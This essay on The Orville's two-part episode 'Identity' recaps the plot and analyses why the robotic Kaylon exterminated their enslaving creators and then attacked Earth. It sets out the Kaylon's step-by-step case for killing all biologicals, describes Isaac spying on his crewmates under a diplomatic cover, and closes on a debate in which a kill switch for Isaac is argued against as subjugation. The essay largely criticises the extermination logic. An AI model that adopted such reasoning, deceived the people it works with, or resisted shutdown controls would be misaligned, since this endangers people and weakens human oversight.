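# The Orville's "Identity" and the Kaylon, robots who exterminated their creators

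## The series, the characters and the story of the two episodes

"Identity" is a two-part episode of the American television series *The Orville*. Fox broadcast it on 21 and 28 February 2019, midway through the show's second season. The crew of a starship take a robot crewmate home to his planet, learn that his people exterminated the species that built them, and end up as hostages in an attack on Earth. Brannon Braga and André Bormanis wrote Part 1. The blogger bobcanada92 (2019) points out that both had written for *Star Trek: Voyager* and *Enterprise*. Seth MacFarlane, who created the series and plays its captain, wrote Part 2. Jon Cassar directed both parts.

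### The series and its people

*The Orville* is a comedy-drama set about 400 years from now. It ran for two seasons on Fox, from 2017 to 2019, and for a third on the streaming service Hulu in 2022, as *The Orville: New Horizons*. The Orville is a mid-level exploratory ship of the Planetary Union, an alliance of worlds that includes Earth. TVWeek's *About the New Fox Series 'The Orville'* (2017), a reprint of Fox's press release, puts the Union's fleet at 3,000 ships and says the show will cover both the dangers of outer space and the humorous problems of a workplace. The show is plainly modelled on *Star Trek*, and Brett (2021), in *The Orville, Season 2*, likens the Union to its Federation. Brett thinks the show came into its own in its second season, after a first with a fair amount of lowbrow humour.

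The Union's main enemy at this point is the Krill, a reptilian species who fervently worship a god called Avis and regard everyone else as inferior and soulless. Earlier in the second season, a Krill agent disguised as a human officer began a romance with the Orville's captain to steal his command codes. He let her go home afterwards, hoping this might open relations with her people.

The ship's captain is Ed Mercer. His first officer, Kelly Grayson, is also his ex-wife. Dr Claire Finn runs the sickbay and is raising two sons on board, Marcus and the younger Ty. The crew's superior on Earth is Admiral Tom Halsey. Isaac, the science officer, is a Kaylon, one of the artificial people of the planet Kaylon 1. Their leader, whom the crew first meet in "Identity", has the title Kaylon Primary, though some reviewers write "Kaylon Prime".

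Before "Identity", viewers knew little about why Isaac was on the ship. The Union had offered a posting to any Kaylon willing to take it, as a first step towards relations with a secretive world. "I was chosen to represent my planet," Isaac says in the line quoted at the top of The Orville Wiki's *Isaac*, and he calls the job an ideal opportunity to study human behaviour. He never joined the Union, and he sent reports home. Shortly before the two-parter, Snowden (2019), in *'The Orville' Actor Mark Jackson Teases Season 2 Revelations About Isaac*, still described him as a representative there to foster better relations. Isaac often told his crewmates that they were less intelligent than he was, and in the first episode Mercer called the Kaylon "legendarily racist". None of this looked sinister at the time. The A.V. Club's *The Orville takes Isaac home in a fantastic episode* admits taking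 the "vague diplomatic mission" at face value.

Viewers also knew that Isaac and Claire were a couple. Their romance begins in "A Happy Refrain", which Fox had shown three weeks earlier. Claire asks him to a concert, and *Robot Isaac Takes Human Form For Romance On 'The Orville'* quotes his reason for accepting: "Such an outing would yield substantial data regarding human behavioral patterns." He is a poor date, and when he is told to be more spontaneous, he turns up in her bedroom in the middle of the night with a cake. She calls it off. He wins her round with an evening in the ship's simulator, a room that generates artificial environments, where he gives himself a human appearance, and they sleep together. Isaac then considers the study finished and breaks up with her. According to TV Fanatic's *A Happy Refrain*, he changes his mind because of an error in one of his calculations. He runs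 a diagnostic and finds that Claire's presence has altered his programming, so that her absence now causes faults. He apologises to her on the bridge, under artificial rain, and she takes him back.

### Part 1: the visit to Kaylon 1

The episode opens with Isaac beating Marcus and Ty at a game. Claire comes home, and she and Isaac tell the boys they are a couple, which the boys have known for weeks. Ty is delighted. Then Isaac stiffens, the lights in his eyes go out and he falls to the floor.

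Neither Claire nor the chief engineer, John LaMarr, can do anything for Isaac, because the Union knows almost nothing about how a Kaylon works. Mercer asks Halsey for permission to take him to Kaylon 1, where no Union ship has ever been. Halsey agrees, partly out of concern for Isaac and partly because the visit might persuade the Kaylon to join the Union: "God knows we could use a strong ally against the Krill." He warns Mercer that the planet is too remote for anyone to come to the ship's aid.

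When the Orville arrives, the Kaylon shut off its power, scan it, and send landing coordinates. The ship descends to a city of enormous towers and docks beside one. The Kaylon inside all look like Isaac, except that their eyes glow red instead of blue. Primary tells the visitors that nothing is wrong with Isaac. He had gathered the data his people wanted, so they switched him off and now intend to take him apart and recycle him. The crew plead for him, and the Kaylon turn him back on. But Isaac announces that he is staying on Kaylon 1, and he sees no purpose in saying goodbye to the boys. Claire tells him he can at least pretend to care. He goes to say goodbye, and Ty, who had been counting on having a father, takes it badly.

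Mercer and Kelly meanwhile argue that the Kaylon should join the Union. The Kaylon leaders respond by citing humanity's record of killing and greed. They also bring up a prank from the first season, in which Gordon Malloy, the ship's helmsman, stuck the plastic features of a Mr. Potato Head toy onto Isaac's face. They ask whether the humiliation was meant to amuse, and Mercer points out that Isaac retaliated by amputating Gordon's leg. The leaders say they need more time.

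The crew give Isaac a farewell party. Gordon sings, there is cake, and Isaac gives a speech taken almost word for word from Sally Field's Oscar speech. Ty hands him a crayon drawing of the four of them as a family. Isaac replies that he does not need it, since he has Claire and the boys stored in memory, and Ty runs off. On his way off the ship, Isaac stops in the corridor, looks at the drawing for a few seconds and drops it on the floor.

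Ty finds the drawing, which leads to the rest of the plot. Claire finds him sitting in a holographic tree in the simulator and tries to explain that Isaac is a machine and does not feel things as people do. Ty insists that Isaac felt something for them. After she leaves, he slips out through the airlock to give the drawing back. He hides in a shaft when some Kaylon come past, drops the drawing and climbs down after it to a tunnel at the bottom.

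By now Mercer is uneasy. Bortus, the second officer, and Talla Keyali, the head of security, have detected thousands of large spheres on the planet's surface, all giving off radiation typical of heavy weapons. Mercer also finds it odd that machines need so long to answer a yes-or-no question. Claire then reports that Ty is missing. Bortus locates him forty metres underground, and the search party finds him trembling near a cavern full of humanoid skeletons.

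Some summaries of the episode put the number of dead at hundreds of thousands, others at billions. Both figures come from the same few minutes of story. As bobcanada92 recounts the scene, Talla's scan shows hundreds of thousands of skeletons in one chamber, Kelly's scan from the ship shows thousands of similar chambers across the planet, and Mercer then confronts the Kaylon over billions of dead. Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *The Orville S2.8* (2019) also gives billions, which is the total for the whole planet.

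Isaac explains that the dead are the Builders, the biological species that made the Kaylon, and that the Kaylon eradicated them after what he calls an irresolvable conflict. The Kaylon never intended to join the Union. They sent Isaac to find out whether biologicals, their word for all living beings, were worth preserving. Primary makes it clear that the Kaylon have decided they are not. The Kaylon mean to expand to other worlds and think coexistence is impossible. Mercer promises that no ship will ever come near the planet again if they let his crew go, but Primary refuses. According to The Orville Wiki's *Identity, Pt. 1*, Claire asks Isaac whether he agrees with all this, and he does not answer.

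Guns spring from the heads of the Kaylon in the hall. Mercer orders Bortus to get the ship away and warn the Union, but the Orville has already lost power, its hatches are opening, and armed Kaylon pour in. The crew destroy a few of them and lose many of their own before the Kaylon herd the survivors into the shuttle bay. Primary takes the captain's chair and sets a course for Earth. The spheres turn out to be warships and follow the Orville into space.

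### Part 2: the attack on Earth

Ty still believes that Isaac will help and runs past the guards to find him. Talla goes after the boy, and a Kaylon shoots her, but Claire saves her life in sickbay. Isaac then escorts the officers to a briefing, where Primary explains why the Kaylon have kept them alive. When they reach Earth, Mercer is to say that the fleet is a diplomatic escort for a Kaylon delegation and get the Union to relax its defences. If he refuses, the Kaylon will let the air out of the shuttle bay with the crew inside. Primary also tells them that the Builders enslaved the Kaylon and punished disobedience with a pain device, and that the Kaylon built Isaac only after the Builders were dead.

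Almost at once, a Union ship, the Roosevelt, approaches to ask what is going on. Its captain, Marcos, is Mercer's old flight instructor. Mercer gives him the cover story, then signs off by offering a "13-button salute", a Union code phrase meaning that a hostile force has taken the ship and that headquarters must be told. Marcos understands the code, but Primary does too, and has the spheres destroy the Roosevelt before it can get away.

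Primary then has Mercer brought to an airlock, where the Kaylon are holding a young ensign they have chosen to punish for the captain's disobedience. Isaac objects that the ensign's knowledge of engineering makes him useful, but Primary sends Isaac away to work on the ship's shields. The Kaylon eject the ensign into space while Mercer watches. Afterwards, Primary questions Isaac in private about his sympathy for the humans and gives him Alex Haley's *Roots*, a book about American slavery, as evidence of what humans are. According to TV Fanatic's *Identity, Pt.2*, Isaac replies that he has not seen such behaviour in present-day humans. Primary also orders him to pick a new name, because he had taken "Isaac" from Isaac Newton.

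In the shuttle bay, the officers settle on a desperate plan to ask the Krill for help, since the Krill have the nearest fleet that could help and the Kaylon threaten them as much as anyone. Yaphit, a gelatinous engineer who can flow through narrow ducts, fetches a gun from the armoury. Bortus shoots the guards with it, and Kelly and Gordon fly a shuttle out of the bay with a Kaylon sphere in pursuit. Somebody must also reach the communications equipment to warn Earth. The only way there is through another duct, too small for an adult, so Ty volunteers to go with Yaphit, and Claire reluctantly lets him. They send the message before two Kaylon arrive. Yaphit kills one by pouring himself inside it, but the other catches Ty. (Snowden (2019), in *'The Orville' Gives Us an Action-Packed Conclusion in 'Identity, Part II'*, has Yaphit and Ty opening the bay doors for the shuttle, but the other detailed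 recaps put the shuttle's escape first.) On Earth, Halsey recalls the whole Union fleet, knowing that most of it is weeks away.

Gordon puts all of the shuttle's power into its engines, and the shuttle is disabled by the time it reaches Krill space. Three Krill destroyers pick it up. Their captain, Dalak, does not believe Gordon and Kelly's story until the pursuing sphere appears and destroys two of the destroyers. Dalak's ship, the third, then destroys the sphere.

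On the Orville, Primary, who is holding Ty and doubts Isaac's loyalty, summons Isaac and orders him to kill the boy. Isaac seems about to comply, but he tears off Primary's head instead. As it shuts down, the head tells him, "You will always be alone." Isaac shoots the other Kaylon in the room, then those on the bridge. He gives Ty the codes for the shuttle bay and asks him to tell Claire that he is sorry. He can stop every Kaylon aboard only with an electromagnetic pulse, which will disable him too. Ty tells him that the family loves him. Isaac looks at the boy without speaking and sets off the pulse.

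Ty frees the crew, who retake the ship just as it reaches Earth. Every Union vessel within range is waiting there, but together they cannot stop the Kaylon. The Orville Wiki's *Identity, Pt. 2* puts the losses in the first minutes at 32 Union ships and six Kaylon. Halsey's cruiser is lost soon after. Three Kaylon spheres break through towards the planet, and the Orville chases them but is heavily damaged when the wreck of another ship hits it. Mercer is preparing to blow up the Orville when Kelly calls from the bridge of a Krill ship leading a Krill war party. Gordon is flying one of their fighters. The combined fleets lose many more ships but force the surviving spheres to retreat. Dalak remarks that Avis must have brought the two sides together for a reason, and takes his ships home. In the next week's episode, the Union and the Krill open peace talks.

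Isaac lies inert in sickbay. Bortus opposes reviving him, but the other officers overrule the objection. Yaphit, who has been inside a Kaylon before, flows into Isaac's body and restarts it. At Union headquarters in New York, Halsey tells Mercer and Kelly that the Union's council may have Isaac shut down permanently, and asks about fitting him with a kill switch. Mercer refuses and offers his personal guarantee instead, and Halsey lets Isaac return to the ship.

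In the last scene Isaac stands at a window, trying to pick out Kaylon 1 among the stars. He tells Claire that he no longer has a home. She answers that he will have to live with being alone for a while, and that humans have an old custom called forgiveness, which also takes time. "But it must have a beginning," she says, and wishes him goodnight.

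## Why the Kaylon killed their makers and then turned on everyone else

The Kaylon explain themselves once in each episode, and the explanations differ. In Part 1, Isaac says only that the conflict with the Builders could not be resolved and, in bobcanada92's account of the scene, that the Kaylon killed them to survive and took no satisfaction in it. Primary calls the Builders "inferior beings who sought to constrain our evolution" and says all other biologicals would eventually do the same. The Orville Wiki quotes him as saying that the Kaylon have "exceeded the informational capacity of this planet", and he says they must spread to other worlds. From Part 1 alone, a viewer could take them for ordinary conquerors. Monsters and Critics, writing about Part 1, said the Builders were killed because the planet had no room for both peoples.

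Slavery comes in a week later. The blogger intuitivefred888 (2022), in *More regarding the Kaylons*, a repost of the fan wiki's article, gives Primary's lines from Part 2. The Kaylon asked their masters for freedom, and the masters responded by "exerting even greater control over us". As the Kaylon expand into the galaxy, Primary goes on, they "will not risk recurrence of such eventuality". That last remark ties the two explanations together, since expansion will bring the Kaylon up against more biologicals, and biologicals enslave. Drawn from both episodes, the whole case runs like this:

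1. The Builders made the Kaylon as servants, and the Kaylon became sentient.
2. The Builders knew it and kept them as slaves anyway, punishing disobedience with a pain device.
3. The Kaylon revolted and killed every Builder.
4. Any other biological species would eventually treat the Kaylon as the Builders did.
5. Isaac's reports on human history, with its wars and its slavery, seemed to confirm this.
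6. The Kaylon have outgrown their planet and must settle others.
7. Coexistence is therefore impossible, and the biologicals have to die.

### K-1 and the family that owned him

Most of what viewers know about the slavery comes from "From Unknown Graves", a third-season episode from July 2022 that MacFarlane directed. Between its other plots, the episode returns to flashbacks of a suburban family of Builders, with silvery skin and red eyes, who take delivery of a household robot, K-1. TV Fanatic (2022) points out that no caption dates these scenes, so a viewer might at first suspect that they are set in the present and that the Kaylon are secretly placing robot servants on another planet.

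Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *The Orville* (2022) describes how one of the two children wants to take K-1 to school, but their father forbids it. K-1 grows curious about a holographic show the family enjoys. He also seems reluctant to follow orders, which makes the parents nervous enough to call the manufacturer. The complaint does not surprise Yan, who invented the Kaylon and runs the company. The robots had to be able to learn and adapt in order to sell, and he had always known that such machines might become sentient. He could recall them, but TV Tropes' *Recap / The Orville Season 3 E07 "From Unknown Graves"* explains that a recall would ruin the company. So he sends out an upgrade that lets the robots feel pain and gives every owner a remote control for inflicting it.

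The children spend an afternoon using the remote on K-1, who collapses, gets up, tries to carry out his last order and collapses again. According to TV Tropes, owners began giving robots impossible orders just to enjoy punishing them for failing. Meanwhile, the Kaylon had learned to communicate with one another in secret and had built weapons into themselves. One night K-1 walks into the parents' bedroom, his head opens, and he shoots them both. He then goes to the children's room and kills them too. MacFarlane films the two children's deaths from a distance, with a wall blocking the view.

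The series treats the Kaylon as sentient. Mind Matters' *Kaylon (characters in Orville)* introduces a sceptical review of a later episode. The review objects that Mercer thinks of the Kaylon as alive for reasons that are "never made clear". Nobody tests whether they are sentient, but Yan half concedes that they are by choosing a pain device as the remedy, because such a device is no use against a machine that cannot suffer or does not mind suffering.

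Whether the Builders knew what the Kaylon had become depends on the Builder. Yan knew. Dan Persons (2022) writes in *The Orville's "From Unknown Graves" Asks Us to Consider the Flawed Logic of Prejudice* that the Builders "steadfastly refuse to acknowledge" what their servants have become, which describes the family better than the man who sold them the robot. But if Primary is right that the Kaylon asked for their freedom, the owners had heard it from the slaves themselves and would have had to make some effort to ignore it.

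*"From Unknown Graves" reveals the heartbreaking history of the Kaylon* (Winter Is Coming, 2022) says it is "hard not to root for" the uprising by the time the pain device appears. Persons goes nearly as far about the murder of the children, which is a different case, writing that their games with the remote don't quite justify it, "but it gets close".

A slave who is tortured for asking for freedom and has no court to turn to has a strong claim to use force against the people holding him. The children were cruel, but their parents had let them have the device they were playing with, and they threatened nobody while they were asleep in bed.

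Killing the whole species is harder still to defend. The billions of Builders must have included infants, and surely some people who had never hurt a Kaylon. Isaac calls it survival, but according to intuitivefred888's account, the Kaylon decided to exterminate the Builders at some unknown point after first turning on their owners. If so, self-defence may justify the uprising, but the extermination relied on a prediction that any Builders left alive would try again. Primary later makes the same prediction about everyone else.

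The best witness for the Kaylon is Timmis, a robot of the Builders' generation to whom a scientist has given emotions. According to TV Tropes, he feels deep guilt over the other biologicals his people have killed but still believes that killing the Builders was the Kaylon's only option. His opinion deserves some weight because his new emotions changed his mind about the wider war but not about the Builders. But he was also one of the slaves, and he doesn't explain why the Kaylon could not have disarmed the surviving Builders or left them behind.

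### From one species to all of them

The Kaylon had known only one biological species well, and that species had owned them. The Builders designed them, sold them and gave them the housework. The Union had done none of this and had offered the Kaylon an alliance. When the Kaylon judged humans, Krill and every species they had yet to meet by the Builders, they were generalising from a single, unusual case.

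Persons reads this as a study of prejudice. The Kaylon assume all organic intelligence is as cruel as their masters were, much as a person wronged by one member of a group comes to hate the rest. Persons thinks the episode offers empathy as the cure. The diagnosis fits, but Persons also says the emotionless Kaylon "logically extrapolate", which gives them too much credit because a careful reasoner with no feelings would still want more than one example. Redshirts Always Die's *The Kaylon are not The Orville's Borg* (2022) says instead that they hate organics for "truly barbaric and emotional reasons".

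Primary's hatred of biologicals may be personal. Graham Hamilton plays both Primary and K-1, and according to TV Tropes they may be the same robot, though this is unconfirmed. If so, children once tortured Primary for fun, which may have shaped his theory of biologicals. That theory also passes to Kaylon who never met a Builder. According to BreezeWiki, a mirror of the fan wiki, Isaac had downloaded "the experiential data" of the Kaylon who came before him, so he started life with their memories of slavery and none of his own to weigh against them.

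Isaac's mission should have given the Kaylon better evidence, and it may once have been a real inquiry. But by the time the Orville arrived, they were building thousands of warships while telling Mercer they needed more time to decide whether to join the Union. TV Tropes' *Recap / The Orville S2 E8 E9 "Identity"* concludes that they never considered joining and used Isaac to confirm what they already suspected.

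When the Kaylon leaders brought up humanity's past, Kelly admitted that the record was spotty, but said that people had changed and that the Union treated its members equally. She defended the Mr. Potato Head prank as an attempt to teach Isaac about humour. The prank was a poor joke, but much less serious than a pain device. According to TV Tropes, the crew also conceded that the Kaylon might have killed the Builders in self-defence. The Kaylon replied that the potential for slavery was still there.

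Primary predicts that biologicals will "eventually" enslave the Kaylon. Because he gives no date, no conduct by the Union could prove him wrong. Even after a century of decent behaviour, he could say that they hadn't started yet. Halsey's later wish to fit Isaac with a kill switch suggests that the fear had some basis, but Mercer's refusal is evidence against the claim that biologicals will inevitably give in to the temptation to enslave them.

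### *Roots* and a new name

Primary cites Alex Haley's *Roots* (1976) as evidence against humanity. The book follows Kunta Kinte, a young man whom slavers seize in West Africa and ship to America, and his descendants there. Isaac, the only Kaylon who had lived among humans, replies that he had not seen present-day humans behave this way.

Primary uses *Roots* only as evidence that humans enslaved one another, but the book is equally evidence that later humans were appalled by slavery. Haley presented Kunta Kinte as his own ancestor and wrote the book to condemn slavery, and a huge number of Americans read it.

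In the same conversation, Primary orders Isaac to give up his name. The Orville Wiki compares this to the slaveholders' early demand that Kunta Kinte accept a new name, Toby. Unlike Kunta Kinte's owners, Primary lets Isaac choose the new name. But he has just condemned slavery, and he is now controlling a subordinate's identity and will soon order him to kill a child to prove his obedience.

The A.V. Club's *The Orville goes big and goes home* enjoyed the order about the name and called Primary's view of human history "pretty accurate", but said that making Isaac read *Roots* "was a bit much". That seems a fair complaint about subtlety, since viewers already know that the Kaylon were slaves and the book underlines the comparison with a real atrocity.

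The title of "From Unknown Graves" repeats the comparison less directly. Den of Geek's *The Orville: New Horizons Season 3 Episode 7 Review* traces the phrase to "The Witnesses", Henry Wadsworth Longfellow's poem against American slavery. Longfellow imagines the skeletons of chained slaves crying out as witnesses from the sea floor, whereas the skeletons in the caverns on Kaylon 1 are those of the masters.

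### The case for striking first

Primary's fear is somewhat reasonable for a Kaylon, whose body can last for millions of years, according to intuitivefred888. Suppose the chance of some species enslaving the Kaylon were one in a thousand per century. A human could ignore that risk, but if it never changed, the chance of it happening at least once in a million years would be more than 99.99 per cent.

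The Kaylon's argument wrongly assumes that the risk stays the same and that killing is the only way to reduce it. The Kaylon were far ahead of the Union in technology, and the Orville's crew could not even switch one of them back on. They were not striking an enemy who was about to attack, but one who might do so some day, and who had no plan to attack them and no means of enslaving them. The same reasoning would justify the Union in exterminating the Kaylon, and on better evidence, since the Kaylon had already wiped out one species and announced that they would wipe out the rest.

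Mercer offered to keep every ship away from the Kaylon, which would have satisfied a people whose main worry was slavery. Primary refused because the Kaylon needed other worlds, so fear of slavery explains little of that decision.

The need for space doesn't explain much by itself either. Robots don't require air or farmland, and could presumably settle uninhabited planets. TV Tropes says the Kaylon have used up most of their own planet's resources to increase their computing power, and that organics are simply in the way. If that is the motive, the Kaylon are pursuing conquest, and their suffering under the Builders does not excuse it. Primary's contempt for "inferior beings" fits conquest better than fear, because the more inferior biologicals are, the less reason the Kaylon have to fear them.

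The Orville Wiki describes a scene cut from Part 2 in which Mercer, held prisoner in the shuttle bay, wonders whether the Kaylon are simply the next step in evolution. He thinks that even if they fail this time, artificial life may eventually replace biological life. That could happen with kind Builders and no threat to the Kaylon. But if Mercer is right, it doesn't follow that anyone should help bring it about, and machines might outlast biological life without killing anyone.

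### Earlier machines that killed their makers

A critic reviewing *The Orville* for Jammer's Reviews complains that the K-1 flashbacks slide into the "generic" story of AI rising up to slaughter its creators. That story is certainly old. The comparisons below show similarities but don't prove anything about what the show's writers had in mind.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot". Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh instead of metal, but a company sells them as cheap labour, much as Yan's does. A scientist at Čapek's company wants to give them a sense of pain so that they will stop damaging themselves, whereas Yan wants obedience. The robots revolt and kill all of humanity except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Both groups of rebels appeal to human history. Primary cites it as a reason to condemn humans,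 while one of Čapek's robots says that one must kill and rule to become like them.

In the *Star Trek* episode "What Are Little Girls Made Of?" (1966), the android Ruk remembers a race of builders who gave their machines pride and a wish to survive, then grew afraid and began switching them off. The androids overrode their programming and destroyed the builders. The Orville Wiki quotes Ruk then telling the humans in front of him that they are inconsistent and inferior too. Primary's speech in Part 1 is close to this, both in its contempt and in how it moves from condemning the dead makers to condemning living strangers. But Ruk's makers were trying to shut the androids down, and Ruk, unlike the Kaylon, has no fleet and no plan for the galaxy.

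In "Prototype", a 1996 episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, two warring species build robots to fight for them. When the species make peace and try to terminate the robots, the robots kill both species and continue the war against each other. intuitivefred888 says the Kaylon follow the same storyline. bobcanada92 finds the two only slightly similar, which seems more accurate. The *Voyager* robots cannot build more of their own kind, so they kidnap a biological engineer to do it, whereas the Kaylon can build as many as they like and don't have that reason to keep anyone alive.

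Reviewers most readily compare the episode to *Battlestar Galactica*. Brett calls the discovery of the dead Builders "Battlestar Galactica-like", and Monsters and Critics notes how much "Kaylon" sounds like "Cylon", the name of that show's robots. In the 1978 series, a reptilian race built the Cylons and then died out. intuitivefred888 compares its fate to the Builders', although the pilot says only that the race died off long ago. In the remake that began in 2003, humans build the Cylons, who rebel, withdraw and return decades later to destroy humanity. According to Redshirts Always Die, this version suits the Kaylon much better than the usual comparison with the Borg, *Star Trek*'s half-machine conquerors, because its Cylons can take different sides in a war, as Isaac does. However, the remake's Cylons attack the people who built them, while the Kaylon have already killed their builders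 and go after people who never harmed them.

The geth of the video game series *Mass Effect* are perhaps the most useful parallel. These machine servants become sentient, and when their makers, the quarians, try to shut them down, the geth fight back and win. TV Tropes finds the Kaylon rebellion almost identical, apart from the pain device and the extermination. But intuitivefred888 notes that the geth keep to themselves after the surviving quarians flee. Although their grievance and victory are much like those of the Kaylon, the geth do not conclude that everyone else has to die.

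## Why Isaac changed sides, and whether he could be trusted again

Isaac had as much reason to accept Primary's argument as any other Kaylon. He carried the older robots' memories of slavery, and his own reports had supplied the evidence against humanity. Yet he killed Primary and disabled himself to save the people he had spied on. He never said why, so viewers had to infer his motives from a handful of scenes. Nick Wanserski of The A.V. Club liked the lack of an explanation and expected the show to return to it.

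### What he says and does

When Claire asks Isaac in Part 1 whether he agrees with the extermination, he doesn't answer. His silence is ambiguous, but he had no obvious reason to keep quiet if he agreed. Primary had already announced the plan, and Isaac had never hesitated to tell his crewmates unwelcome things.

At the airlock, Isaac argues for sparing the young ensign because the man's knowledge of engineering is useful. The excuse is thin, since the chief engineer is alive in the shuttle bay and Isaac knows the ship well himself. He may be looking for a reason that Primary would accept. But when Primary sends Isaac away to work on the shields, he goes, and the ensign dies.

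When Primary orders Isaac to kill Ty, Isaac again objects on tactical grounds first. He protests that the boy's death will only harden the crew's resolve, according to Alejandro Rojas in Den of Geek's *The Orville Season 2 Episode 9 Review*. Primary calls him irrational and reminds him that he wasn't there when the Builders enslaved the Kaylon. Isaac's objection is sensible, but it doesn't explain what he does next. A loyal Kaylon might refuse an order he thought was counterproductive, but he wouldn't tear off his leader's head, promise to protect the boy and shut down every Kaylon on the ship. By then, Isaac must have rejected the invasion itself.

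His apology to Claire supports the same conclusion. He had apologised to her once before, after their break-up, and won her back. This time he expected to die within minutes and had nothing to gain.

The timing is less flattering to Isaac. If he could have set off the pulse earlier, he let the crew of the Roosevelt and the ensign die first. He should have acted sooner if he had come to believe that killing biologicals was wrong, so his behavior fits better with being unable to bring himself to kill Ty in particular.

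### Attachment, usefulness or projection

That supports Brett's reading that the invasion fails largely because Isaac has formed "deep family ties" to Claire and her sons. The Spool's *The Orville Recap* (2019) also credits his love for the family, but adds that he never lived under the Builders. This may have made him easier to win over, but it can't be the whole explanation, because he had downloaded the experiences of Kaylon who did. He also had at least seventeen months among humans to set against those memories, since BreezeWiki has him on the Orville by September 2419 and The Orville Wiki dates the invasion to February 2421.

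After Part 1, Wanserski suggested that the romance had shown Isaac an "underlying utility to empathy and interpersonal connection" more than it had changed his logic. This fits "A Happy Refrain", in which Isaac goes back to Claire because he functions badly without her. It explains the pulse less well, because Claire and the boys would be of no use to Isaac once he was switched off. He must have come to value their survival for its own sake, which leaves little difference between Wanserski's account and Brett's.

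MacFarlane had something like this in mind when he wrote the romance. In *Seth MacFarlane on Using Science Fiction to Explore Humanity*, a 2019 episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, he said he had wondered what emotion would be like in "somebody who can't feel". He found a model in "I've Grown Accustomed to Her Face", from *My Fair Lady*. The musical's cold hero, Henry Higgins, would never sing a love song, so he sings about having got used to a woman's presence.

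Rojas was much less charitable after Part 1. In Den of Geek's *The Orville Season 2 Episode 8 Review*, he argued that the crew had projected their own love onto a machine and ignored the truth it kept telling them. Isaac had called attachment a cognitive defect. Rojas compared their love for Isaac to his own for his old MacBook, which has never answered him. "He will not love or care for anyone," he wrote of Isaac. A week later, he thought Isaac was plainly influenced by his connection to Ty.

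Part 2 proves Ty right about Isaac, but it doesn't show that Ty had good grounds for his belief. A lonely boy who wanted a father might have believed the same of a machine that cared nothing for him. Three years later, Mark Jackson, who plays Isaac, told TV Fanatic that when Isaac looks sad or contemplative, "it's our projecting onto him". Jackson sees a curious, logical being who is reprogramming himself to deal with humans more efficiently, but he doesn't hold to this view entirely. When Isaac proposes to Claire in the third season, he promises to look after all her descendants because they will be fascinating to observe. Jackson suspects that this explanation is Isaac "putting on a bit of a face".

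The second season's finale, "The Road Not Taken", shows what would have happened without Isaac and Claire's romance. After a time-travel accident lets her see her future, a younger Kelly turns Mercer down for a second date. They never marry, he never commands the Orville, and Claire never joins the crew. Isaac therefore never changes sides, and the Kaylon destroy Earth and conquer half the known galaxy. Brett takes this to confirm that Isaac's feeling of family made the difference.

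The writers clearly thought so. But the bad timeline is a poor test because it changes too much at once. Isaac loses Mercer and Kelly as well as Claire and the boys, so even if humans in general had won him over, rather than Claire's family, he would have had less reason to side with them. The survivors repair history by sending Claire back to erase the younger Kelly's memory. When Carroll asked MacFarlane whether restoring the good timeline meant killing billions of people in the bad one, he said, "Yeah, probably."

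### Machines that deny having feelings

The Kaylon say they have no emotions, but critics doubted this. Rojas thought Primary acted from revenge or a fear of being enslaved again, and Isaac from attachment, so neither was the logical robot he was supposed to be. Alasdair Stuart of Sci-Fi Bulletin also saw fear behind the Kaylon's desire for information, and wondered whether they felt guilt. He wrote that the mass graves serve no purpose unless the Kaylon want to remember what they did. Fear is easy to see in Primary's speeches. The evidence for guilt is weaker, since machines that didn't care about the dead might also have left the bones where they were.

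Primary's last words, "You will always be alone," puzzled both Rojas and Wanserski. Rojas asked why a robot without emotion should care, and Wanserski said the line would mean more if being alone seemed to matter to the Kaylon.

The Kaylon could be right when they tell the Orville's crew that they have no feelings, but wrong that they reason neutrally. Fear makes an animal watch for threats, overestimate them and strike early. A machine could do the same without feeling anything, and Primary's reasoning about biologicals fits that description. Isaac's attachment might likewise be a settled priority that he gives to three people without feeling any warmth, in which case he would not be neutral either.

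The Kaylon could also be mistaken about what goes on inside them. The philosopher David Kyle Johnson compares Isaac with Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Data denies only that he has emotions, whereas Isaac says he is not conscious at all. Johnson asks whether Isaac might be conscious as humans are without knowing it, or might have another type of consciousness. He compares this to the dance bees use to tell one another where nectar is, which we might call a different type of language instead of saying that only humans use language. Mimi Marinucci takes up these questions in "Loving Isaac", a chapter of *Exploring The Orville*, an essay collection edited by Johnson and Berry (2021).

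Isaac might be conscious without knowing it. A baby can hurt without having the thought that it is in pain, and Isaac might likewise have experiences that he has never learned to classify as experiences. If the Kaylon taught him that only biologicals have feelings, he would deny having any, whether or not he did. His denial is therefore weak evidence that he feels nothing, and his kindness to Ty doesn't settle the question either, because a machine might protect a child without feeling anything.

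MacFarlane told Carroll it was reasonable to assume that artificial intelligence would become conscious at some point, if it hadn't already. He defended Isaac's romance with Claire by saying of Isaac, "He's a person." He also said it would be immoral to keep a sentient robot for sex. Since he describes Isaac as unable to feel, he apparently thinks a conscious machine can be a person without emotions. But he must also think Isaac is wrong to say he isn't conscious.

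In Mind Matters' *Should We Love or Hate an Intelligent Robot?*, Gary Varner finds the show's treatment of Isaac muddled. The site belongs to the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which promotes "human exceptionalism". Varner says it "should not be possible" for Isaac to override his programming to protect Ty, and that the show never properly addresses whether there is more to him than metal. It treats him as a person when blaming him but as a robot when trying to impress viewers.

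The complaint about blame is fair, and it partly applies to the third season. The claim that Isaac couldn't have changed sides is weaker, because it assumes that his programming contained a fixed rule of loyalty. The show portrays him as a machine that learns and rewrites parts of itself, and such a machine could come to value Ty's life over Primary's orders.

### The kill switch

Isaac's change of heart saved Earth, but it was also the second time he had turned on the people around him. When Halsey suggests a kill switch in case it happens again, Mercer answers that this way of thinking led the Kaylon to murder their creators. He offers his personal guarantee instead. According to The Spool, he also points out that Isaac is alone and could provide intelligence if the Kaylon return.

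Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *The Orville, S2.9* (2019) sides with Mercer: "Loyalty through the threat of death isn't loyalty at all." The blogger calls such loyalty subjugation, but admits that Halsey and Bortus are "not necessarily wrong" to worry.

They had more cause than the Builders did. The Builders hurt servants who had done nothing worse than hesitate over an order, just to keep the housework done. Halsey was dealing with an officer who had spied for an enemy and stood by while that enemy seized his ship and set out to destroy Earth. Stuart, in Sci-Fi Bulletin's review of Part 2, calls Isaac "kind of a war criminal". A human officer with that record would probably face a court, even if he had changed sides at the last minute. Owners also used the pain device for fun, whereas the kill switch would do nothing while Isaac stayed loyal to the Union.

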